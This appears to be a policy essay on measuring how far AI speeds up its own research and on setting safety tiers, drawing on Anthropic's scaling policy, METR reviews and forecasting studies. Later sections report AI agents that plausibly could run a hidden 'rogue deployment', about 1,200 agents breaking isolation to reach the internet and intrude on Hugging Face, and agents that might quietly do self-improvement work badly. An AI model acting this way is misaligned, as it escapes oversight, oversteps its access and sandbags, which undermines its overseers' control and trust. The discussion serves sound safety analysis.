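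OpenAI's figures on longer tasks are more modest. Over roughly six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Because that figure excludes failed tasks, agents finished fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. An intervention might be as small as "yes, go ahead" or as large as a rescue from a hopeless approach. The published data also stop at eight hours, so they don't directly show how the intern does on tasks of a few days, which are part of its definition.

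### Removing all the people

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) approaches automation by asking what would happen to an industry's output if nobody could work in it any more, rather than by adding up the tasks that AI does. In farming, output would fall by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farm workers vastly more productive, but these machines would sit idle without people.

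Cotra defines *adequacy* as the first point at which AI could make some progress without people, however slowly and wastefully. At *parity*, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows a computer down and adds expense. She applies the three stages to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production includes chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power plants.

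Suppose a company with both people and AI makes 100 units of research progress a year. Before adequacy, it would make 0 units without its people and perhaps 60 without its AI. The two losses add up to 140, more than the total of 100, because people and AI make each other more productive. At adequacy, the company might make 2 units without its people. At parity, it might make 30 without its people and slightly less than 30 without its AI. People would still be better at many parts of the job, and losing them would still greatly reduce progress. Cotra earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its progress, which would leave more than 75 units in this example. She places that point somewhat beyond parity. At supremacy, the company would make more than 100 units without its people.

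In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research had probably not yet reached adequacy. She expected that teams of agents left entirely to themselves would get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. But she wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing very bad code might still advance the field a little over years. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity might follow a couple of years later. McCandlish's summary of METR's review doesn't settle whether AI research has reached adequacy, since agents could fail at the most important contributions and still make the 2 units that adequacy requires.

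An average over tasks can't settle it either. In the ten-task project, AI was at AL3 or above for 93% of the hours, but the project never starts unless a person or the agents can decide that the question is worth asking. Some tasks, though, exist only because people are involved. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising key results, which agents might not need if they had other ways to share them.

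Replacing one entry-level researcher is a very different test, because her colleagues still choose the questions, notice when a result looks wrong, and redirect the agents when they get stuck. An agent that needs help every few hours could do her job tolerably well but would be useless in a lab with no people. The test gets harder as agents replace more researchers. If each replacement needs an hour of a senior researcher's day, eight fill an eight-hour day. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and that the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. That is consistent with agents replacing some entry-level work, though a company can cut junior hiring for other reasons.

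Being able to replace a junior researcher does not guarantee that AI can do research without any humans, or vice versa. Cotra's crowd of wasteful agents would count as adequate if it made any progress at all, at any cost, but it would make no sense to hire it in place of a graduate. A threshold based on replacing a stated group of staff at comparable cost, which some companies use, may therefore be reached before or after adequacy.

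Another drawback of basing a tier on adequacy is that, as Cotra points out, it will be hard to tell when AI reaches it, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do the work. A company could run a small test by giving agents a fixed amount of computing power and a model to improve, then letting no one send them a message for a month. It would be some evidence against adequacy if the model stopped improving after the first week, but if it kept improving, sceptics could fairly object that people had chosen the problem and set up the computers.

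## Acceleration of AI progress and how it is defined

Acceleration is the rate of AI progress divided by the rate expected without AI's contribution to research. An acceleration of 2 means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have without AI's help. Acceleration differs from the amount of research work that agents do, because agents can take over much of a company's research work without making its models improve any faster, for instance if they mostly tidy code and write reports.

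Nobody can observe how fast a frontier company would move without AI, because they all now use it. Any figure for acceleration therefore depends on what is measured, what baseline it is compared with, and how long the change must last. These choices can determine whether a company counts as having crossed a threshold.

### The measure, the baseline and the duration

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, using methods that need only a third as much compute as last year's methods for the same result. Measured against last year's methods, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10^26 operations.

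Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Newer models are harder to assess because outsiders don't know how much compute went into them. For the whole process of making a model, the paper collects estimates of efficiency gains that range from a factor of 3.5 to a factor of 10 a year.

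A capability index combines scores from many tests into one number, so it doesn't require compute figures. Epoch AI and Anthropic each have their own index, and the two can show different accelerations for the same models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while the top end of Epoch AI's index is driven more by progress in mathematics. If the number of points gained per year doubles, the rate of progress has doubled only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

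Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely because he thinks coding agents matter more for starting a feedback loop. His choice seems right for a tier meant to catch AI speeding up its own development, but such an index is a poor guide to how soon a model will be able to help with a biological weapon, for example.

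Another option is to count the months between model generations. If a company used to take a year to produce a new generation and now takes six months, its rate of progress has doubled, provided each generation brings the same improvement. But this measure depends on a judgment about what counts as a generation. For example, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 might be a full generation or a fraction of one.

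The baseline can be a past rate or an estimate of what developers would be achieving now without AI. A past rate is easier to measure, but it depends on the period. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look fast. But developers were already using coding assistants by then, and including that help in the baseline makes the later gain look smaller.

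The length of the measuring period matters because companies release models intermittently, which makes measured progress uneven. Suppose a company normally gains 3 index points a quarter, then gains 9, 2, 2 and 2 over the next four quarters. Its rate of progress tripled in the first quarter, but over the whole year it was only 25% above normal. A longer measuring period reduces such false alarms, but it also delays the response to a real acceleration, when delay is most harmful.

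### The calculation in Anthropic's policy

A dramatic acceleration of AI progress is one of two ways to meet the research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. This condition is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate.

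In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve by a factor of 3 a year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. The factor is 81 rather than 18 because each year's improvement multiplies the previous year's.

If compute keeps growing at its usual 3 times a year, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27 times a year (81 / 3 = 27). That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3. In logarithmic terms, algorithms must improve at triple their former rate for overall progress to double. Algorithmic efficiency would then double about every two and a half months at the threshold, compared with about every seven and a half at the baseline.

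The required change is even larger if algorithms contributed less to the baseline. If compute had grown 5-fold a year and algorithms had improved 1.8-fold, the baseline would still be 9-fold. But algorithms would have to improve 16.2-fold in a year, which is nearly five times their former rate on a logarithmic scale.

A company could also reach 81 by expanding its compute 27 times in a year while its algorithms improved at the old rate. Anthropic excludes this case by requiring that research automation, rather than extra staff or chips, could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

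The earlier definition, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), used a fixed historical baseline. The threshold was met if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it would have in two years at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic assumed that compute had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms had contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training had contributed a factor of 3. Together these multiply to growth of about 35 times a year, or 1,225 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

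These figures were rough, and Anthropic called the last factor of 3 an informal estimate. Cunningham and colleagues report a range of 3.5 to 10 for the factor by which everything except compute improves each year. The baseline would be about 15 and the threshold about 216 at the low end of that range, rising to 42 and 1,764 at the high end. The threshold always requires the pace of progress to double, but a company that compared its growth in effective compute with the printed figure of 1,000 could be wrong about whether it had met that requirement.

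In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic chose the first meaning. It wrote on its website that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it described "some substantive changes" intended to reflect the original aim better. The change was large for anyone who had read the threshold as doubled productivity, because researchers can become twice as productive well before the rate of progress doubles.

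The July revision dealt with another ambiguity by requiring progress to be double two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such contributions. An extended rate has to cover at least three model generations. Suppose the fastest such rate was 10 index points a year, researchers without AI would now manage 6, and the actual rate is 14. Progress is then 2.3 times what it would be without AI, but only 1.4 times the fastest earlier rate, so the company hasn't met the threshold.

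Anthropic's reason is that AI might merely be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. If overall progress is steady, there is a strong argument that it will stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. This fits the worry that dangerous abilities will arrive before safeguards, since safeguards have to keep up with the actual pace of progress. But a company whose AI is offsetting a slowdown depends heavily on its agents, and if the cause of the slowdown, such as a shortage of chips, went away, the pace could jump with little warning.

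Because Anthropic may count expected progress, it doesn't have to wait a year to decide whether it has met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic relied on expected future models and its overall rate of progress when it announced in November that it had met the threshold.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

When AI speeds up particular research tasks, AI progress as a whole speeds up by less, for two reasons. The parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up limit how fast a researcher can work, and inputs other than researchers limit how fast the field can advance.

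Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, describes the limit on the researcher. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI speeds up 80 hours of that work tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours, an overall speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did the 80 hours of work instantly, the project would take 20 hours, so the speed-up could never exceed 5 times.

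In a simple illustrative power law, the field's rate of progress is proportional to the amount of research labour raised to an exponent below 1. The exponent is below 1 because extra researchers share the same chips, duplicate each other's work and run out of the easiest ideas. Ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the rate of progress with an exponent of 0.5, and 2.0 times with an exponent of 0.3. The table applies the same two exponents to other cases.

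| | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from 10 times the labour | 3.2 times | 2.0 times |
| Progress from 3.6 times the labour, as in the Amdahl example | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| Labour needed for double the progress | 4 times | 10 times |
| Labour needed for triple the progress | 9 times | 39 times |

The last row applies to Anthropic's example, in which algorithms must improve three times as fast as before if compute growth doesn't change. A company might need the equivalent of 9 or 39 times its research labour to reach that rate. Doubling everyone's productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by only 41% or 23%.

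According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while METR estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times. A power law relating productivity to acceleration with an exponent of about 0.26 could explain the gap, but so could exaggerated self-reports. METR treated the employees' answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence.

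### Inferring researcher speed from code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more researchers are getting done, which he called researcher uplift, from code output instead of self-reports. An uplift of 2 is worth as much as every researcher working twice as fast at everything. Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

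In his simplest model, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. A researcher's total output is

output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

Eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.5, or an uplift of about 2.8.

Kwa found that accounting for code's dependence on other work changes the answer surprisingly little, because the eightfold rise in code is itself evidence of how well code substitutes for that work. If every unit of code needed a matching unit of other work, coding that took no time would free half of a researcher's week. She could then do twice as much other work, so she could use at most twice as much code. If researchers spend their time sensibly, their writing eight times as much code suggests that they gain something from the extra code.

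His argument also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In an early-2025 trial by METR, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. At the middle estimate of 1.83, an eightfold rise in lines amounts to a 4.4-fold rise in useful code, and the simple model gives an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa replied that wordier code can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and output per person has since risen from 2.5 to 8 times the old level.

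Low-value code is a harder problem for him. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the true increase is closer to 2.5 times, which lowers the uplift to about 1.6. One software developer replied that agents let his team test more product ideas, but it found good ones about as often as before. Another reader pointed out that much of Anthropic's new code probably goes into products, which may win customers without advancing research. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more enjoyable, or because managers can count it.

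Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5 times, and some of his colleagues disagreed. Anthropic could narrow the range by having people or models remove unnecessary lines from samples of old and new code, then rate the rest by its value to research. Until then, an eightfold rise in code is good evidence that researchers work faster, but weak evidence that they work more than twice as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and compute raised to the power 0.45. By that formula, with compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.5 at Anthropic would speed up research about 1.7 times, and doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate was therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling. The formula doesn't help much without good inputs. The blogger thezvi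 writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Bottlenecks and feedback loops

People who expect the acceleration to stay modest usually point to the compute needed for experiments. A lab needs chips to test its ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

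A lab might have enough chips to run 50 experiments a week, but its researchers prepare only 40. If agents then prepare 400, the lab can still run only 25% more experiments than before, so the main benefit has to come from choosing the best 50 of the 400. That benefit could be large if agents or people can tell in advance which ideas are promising, but if the only way to tell is to run the experiment, most of the extra ideas are useless.

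Whitfill and Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried in an earlier paper to estimate how far labour can substitute for experimental compute, but the results were inconclusive. The agents also need chips that the lab could otherwise use for experiments. More capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but this loop is slower than software improvement, and shortages of power or capital could limit it.

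Progress can also stall when AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them tenfold. The total falls from 100 to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Cutting that process's compute a thousandfold would still leave a total of just over 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture.

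Diminishing returns are a separate obstacle, since each discovery can make the next one harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. AI works against this trend because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop is strong enough to produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI capabilities keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

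Their basic condition for algorithms has three quantities:

a + (b × c) > 1

A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the size of new improvements by *a* per cent, leaving aside any help from better AI. This term captures diminishing returns. The same rise increases AI capability by *c* per cent, and each 1% rise in AI capability makes new improvements *b* per cent larger. Progress accelerates only if *a* + *bc* exceeds 1, because once efficiency has risen by 1%, new improvements must be 1% larger just to keep the percentage growth rate the same.

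For example, if *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the sum is 0.8. AI helps, but growth gradually slows unless someone adds more researchers or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 1.4, the sum is 1.1 and growth speeds up by itself. Growth can slow again later if a bottleneck starts to limit progress and lowers *b*.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the gain has been around 9% per point. The shortfall is large, because over ten points a 9% gain multiplies productivity by 2.4 and a 15% gain multiplies it by 4.0. But they find that the gain per point has been rising lately, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

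I would not put much weight on the exact gap between 9% and 15%.

The 9% comes from engineers' reports of their own speed-up, which they may overstate, and the 15% depends on estimates of algorithmic progress that differ widely. The calculation also came out in September, before METR's report on Anthropic.

METR's near-doubling doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' result, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, whereas they ask what would happen if compute stopped growing. A company could double its rate of progress once, with AI's help, and then continue at the new rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model inspired by those used for epidemics, in which a reproduction number above 1 means that each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. Higher research productivity can speed up progress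 without pushing that number above 1. If companies share their improvements, the number can also exceed 1 for the whole field even when it is below 1 at every company.

METR had better access than anyone else outside Anthropic to evidence on whether bottlenecks will soon limit AI progress. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but that its view had changed several times during the review and it had little confidence in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

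Some of the missing figures might be safe to publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether a lab's progress sped up because its agents became better researchers or because it paid for many more of them.

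## Does a higher capability level mean a higher risk?

A developer that puts an AI system in a stricter tier because it is good at AI research is relying on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The better AI systems are at AI research, the faster AI improves.
2. The faster AI improves, the sooner dangerous abilities arrive.
3. Safeguards and institutions don't speed up by as much.
4. So a model with more research ability belongs in a stricter tier.

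### Objections and replies

AI's research ability can increase risk through a single lasting gain in speed, even without a runaway process. If a company's progress doubles in speed once and stays at the new rate, the company has half as long to prepare for whatever comes next. Skeptics usually doubt that research ability will speed up progress much, because they expect scarce computing power and diminishing returns to cancel most of the benefit of extra research labour. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, a runaway process isn't close, but he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

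Faster progress might bring dangerous abilities forward by less than the overall rate suggests. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled was for well-specified tasks. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and 20 others (2026), some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, point out that an agent can change AI software and quickly see whether the change helped. Progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. So doubling the rate of progress in coding and mathematics could bring a hacking ability forward by a year, but the ability to help with a biological weapon by only a few months.

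This objection is weak for hacking, where an agent can also see at once whether it has succeeded, but stronger for biology. A company whose models are getting better at research should therefore test them more often for other dangers, rather than assume that every danger has increased by the same amount.

The claim that safeguards will lag is the most disputed, because AI speeds up safety work too. *Iron Makes Iron (2026)*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that every frontier company relies on AI to monitor agents, strengthen its computer security and do safety research. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that threats and defences could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, such as hacking. They worry about defences that depend on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while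 people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines and give them to each recipient.

Suppose at the normal pace a dangerous ability is 24 months away and the safeguard against it will take 18 months, which leaves 6 months to spare. If AI doubles the speed of digital work and the safeguard is entirely digital, the ability arrives after 12 months and the safeguard after 9, which halves the margin to 3 months. If only 6 of the safeguard's 18 months are digital work, and factories, trials or legislation take up the other 12, the safeguard takes 15 months and arrives 3 months after the ability.

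Even digital safety work may speed up less than work on capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents make the fastest progress where they can measure success, and that safety is harder to measure, partly because a system may hide its misbehaviour. But AI might also get good at forecasting attacks before it gets good at helping to carry them out, which would benefit defenders. The paper recommends that companies track how fast each kind of research is speeding up, for instance by surveying safety teams and other teams separately. There is a good case that institutions and physical defences will lag behind capabilities, but until companies publish such figures, the same claim about software safeguards remains unproven.

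Automated research can also raise risk without making research faster. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define an *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Agents could narrow the gap because they leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. But they could also widen it if they produce more code and experiments than people can check, or if researchers who no longer do the work themselves lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

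The argument's last step, from research ability to a stricter tier, leaves out everything else that affects risk. Scribner (2026) writes in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that crossing the threshold of self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself, and that researchers fear a lack of human control combined with rogue agents. A company can monitor the model, limit its access, or refuse to use it for research at all. But someone can remove these limits in a day, just as they can turn off an agent's approval prompts, so the company has to prepare for what the model could do without them.

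Risk also depends on a system's goals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) questions the usual story that a capable system will improve itself. A successor with different aims could threaten the system that built it, as well as people. In a Lawfare podcast, Salib argued that the danger is somewhat lower if systems can recognise the risks of self-improvement before they are capable of it. However, agents at AI companies work on new models because the companies tell them to, whether or not self-improvement would serve the agents' own goals. An agent that saw a reason to avoid this work might refuse openly or quietly do it badly.

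A company also can't assume that a model has good goals when it chooses a tier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Evidence of good goals could justify lighter monitoring of a particular system, but not weaker protection of its weights, because a thief can retrain the model.

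A stricter tier that stopped companies from using AI in research would slow safety research too. *Iron Makes Iron* opposes such a ban but supports outside evaluators inside companies, rigorous security, audits and disclosure of worrying incidents. A stricter tier could include all of these measures.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters disagree most about what happens after progress speeds up. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study with 8 people experienced in AI research or in forecasting AI, and 10 "superforecasters", who had records of accurate prediction on other subjects. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Tripling is a higher threshold than the doubling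 in Anthropic's policy.

The median expert gave a tripling a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. METR also asked for their forecasts if AI passed various tests by 2027. Better-than-human scores on a set of day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected them. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median rose only to 20.5%. When asked to suppose that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

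The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by a similar proportion when they assumed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast. But if acceleration doubles the risk, an estimate of 0.4% rises to 0.8%, while an estimate of 20% rises to 40%.

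The two groups agreed that acceleration raises risk, but disagreed about whether the resulting risk is large enough to justify expensive safeguards. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability. The superforecasters were split on that, and many expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. The medians could easily change with a different sample, because there were only 18 participants and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. They also date from August 2025, before most of the recent growth in the use of agents.

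### Two systems with no natural order

A company that accepts the argument and wants a single scale of tiers still has to rank systems with different strengths. For example, two hypothetical systems might be rated from 0 to 4 for autonomy (how long a task they can finish alone) and for research ability (how well they do AI research when a person directs them). The first, the Operator, scores 4 for autonomy and 1 for research. It can run an online shop for a month, renting servers and recovering from crashes, but its machine-learning experiments are poor. The second, the Specialist, scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for research. It designs better training methods than most researchers, but loses track of a project after a day.

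The Operator is two levels ahead on autonomy and the Specialist is two levels ahead on research, and the ratings don't show which lead matters more. Ranking them would be easy if one system scored at least as high as the other on both ratings. The company can impose a ranking by using each system's higher level, its lower level, or the sum of the two.

| Rule | Operator (autonomy 4, research 1) | Specialist (autonomy 2, research 3) | Which gets the stricter tier |
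|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest level | 4 | 3 | Operator |
| Require the level on both | 1 | 2 | Specialist |
| Add the scores | 5 | 5 | Neither |

Toh and Jain base the tier on a system's highest level on any rating, which suits dangers that need only one ability. For example, the Operator might spread itself across rented servers without knowing anything about AI research. But each added rating puts more systems in the top tier. If a model had an independent 20% chance of reaching the top level on each of ten ratings, it would have an 89% chance of being placed in the top tier.

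Requiring a system to reach the level on both ratings suits dangers that need both abilities, such as a system that develops its own successors. But autonomy depends partly on the software around a model. *Recursive self-improvement is three different things* describes how developers get new abilities out of an unchanged model by improving the software that divides up its tasks. Someone who used such software to raise the Specialist's autonomy from 2 to 3 would move it up a tier without changing its weights.

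The ranking from adding the scores depends on the weight given to each rating, and on the assumption that every step up a scale matters equally. The Specialist leads 8 to 6 if research counts double, but the Operator leads 9 to 7 if autonomy does.

A company can set a separate tier for each danger and apply the matching safeguards. The Operator needs limits on its access to networks, payments and rented computers, while the Specialist needs strong protection of its weights and a check on who is directing it. The company needs an overall ranking only for decisions about the whole model, such as whether to release it, and it is better not to force one otherwise. For those decisions, the safest rule is to use the highest level the model reaches for any danger.

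### An illustrative ladder

The five steps below are illustrative and do not come from a published standard. They describe systems whose autonomy and research ability grow together, so the Operator and the Specialist would not fit neatly into any of them. The responses accumulate, so a system at step 4 also needs the safeguards from steps 1 to 3.

| Step | Demonstration | New danger | Proportionate response |
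|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assists on single tasks | Fixes most of 20 described faults in training code | Faulty or insecure code gets past a hurried reviewer | A person reviews every change |
| 2. Completes day-long tasks under review | Finishes half of a set of new engineering tasks that take a skilled person eight hours | Agents with access to sensitive code and data produce more than people can read | Narrow access, automatic monitoring, and human review of all changes to training and safety code |
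| 3. Runs projects of weeks | Receives a research question and a computing budget, works for a month without help, and gets a result that an outside team reproduces | A thief gains a research staff, and agents make choices that no person has considered | Stronger protection of weights, outside evaluators, and more frequent tests for other dangers |
| 4. Replaces a research team | Takes over a team's subject for three months and matches a comparable human team on the same budget | Progress outruns safeguards, and few people still understand the work | People approve every large training run, and the company reserves computing power for safety work and reports its rate of progress to government |
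| 5. Improves successors without people | In a sealed test, builds a better successor, which then builds a better one itself | Flaws pass from one generation to the next with nobody in a position to notice | No use outside sealed tests until outside reviewers are satisfied that people can stop and correct the process |

Agents create a security problem well before they can replace anyone. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that research agents have the same access as company insiders to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. A compromised agent at step 2 could do this kind of damage even if it didn't speed up research.

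The largest increase in safeguards comes at step 3. In METR's pilot, superforecasters learned little from success at day-long tasks and much more from success at month-long projects. A month of work without help also tests whether agents can notice that an approach has failed and change course, which a day-long task with a clear goal may not test.

The step 4 demonstration is hard to run fairly because people on neighbouring teams may be catching the agents' mistakes. The company should therefore count the hours other staff spend helping the agents, and repeat the trial with a group of connected teams before concluding that the result applies more widely.

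At step 5, small changes can build up over generations. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain points out that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", so systems a few generations later could be quite different from the first. If each generation had a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that its successors inherited, the chance of at least one such flaw within ten generations would be about 40%.

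### Routine AI development and recursive self-improvement

Developers have used AI to build AI for years, so a tier for recursive self-improvement needs a way to distinguish it from ordinary practice. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, Jackson examines this distinction and asks which configurations need stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a system making itself meaningfully more capable, then using the improved version to make further improvements, so that the gains compound. The institute expects this to happen gradually, through better models, tools and connections between agents, rather than in a single breakthrough.

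*Iron Makes Iron* instead draws the line between weak and strong recursion. In *weak recursion*, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when metalworkers used iron tools to produce more iron. In *strong recursion*, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. The first four steps of the ladder are weak recursion, and only the fifth is strong. The post finds ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and OpenAI, but almost no evidence of strong recursion. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

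The two definitions can classify the same company differently. Suppose people at a company choose every research direction, but each model helps them produce the next one faster, in twelve months, then eight, then five. The gains compound, as in the Institute's definition, but the recursion is weak. Recursion can also be strong without compounding gains, as when a system designs a slightly better successor without human help, but that successor makes no further progress.

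The first company's problem is speed, so it needs safeguards ready before each new model, while the second has a problem with control and has to find out what its system built and why. A company can watch for both problems by recording how long each generation takes and who made the main decisions. The first company would be too late if it waited for strong recursion before tightening safeguards, and *Iron Makes Iron* accepts that weak recursion could significantly raise the risks from top systems within about a year.

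Deciding how much of either should trigger a response is harder. When the Institute for Security and Technology announced its project in August, it observed that there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development.

### Hard cases for the ladder

A test of one agent may place a model at step 2, but a company can run 10,000 copies of it. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, once AI systems reach expert level in AI research at today's running costs, one frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Even weak agents become useful in such numbers if the company can check their work with little effort. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding a useful improvement in a day, 1,000 copies will find about ten. Otherwise, somebody has to pick out those ten from 1,000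 proposals, and the extra copies help much less.

Copies can also do things together that no test of a single agent would reveal. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company should therefore apply the ladder to the whole group of agents, at the size it intends to run. If it later wants to run ten times as many, it should test again, even though the model is the same.

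Suppose a model passes the test for step 4, but the company bars its own researchers from using it. The model then doesn't speed up the company's research, and it makes no changes to training code that need review. But a thief could still run it, so it stays at step 4. The company should protect the model's weights at the level step 4 requires, and have the other safeguards ready before lifting the ban.

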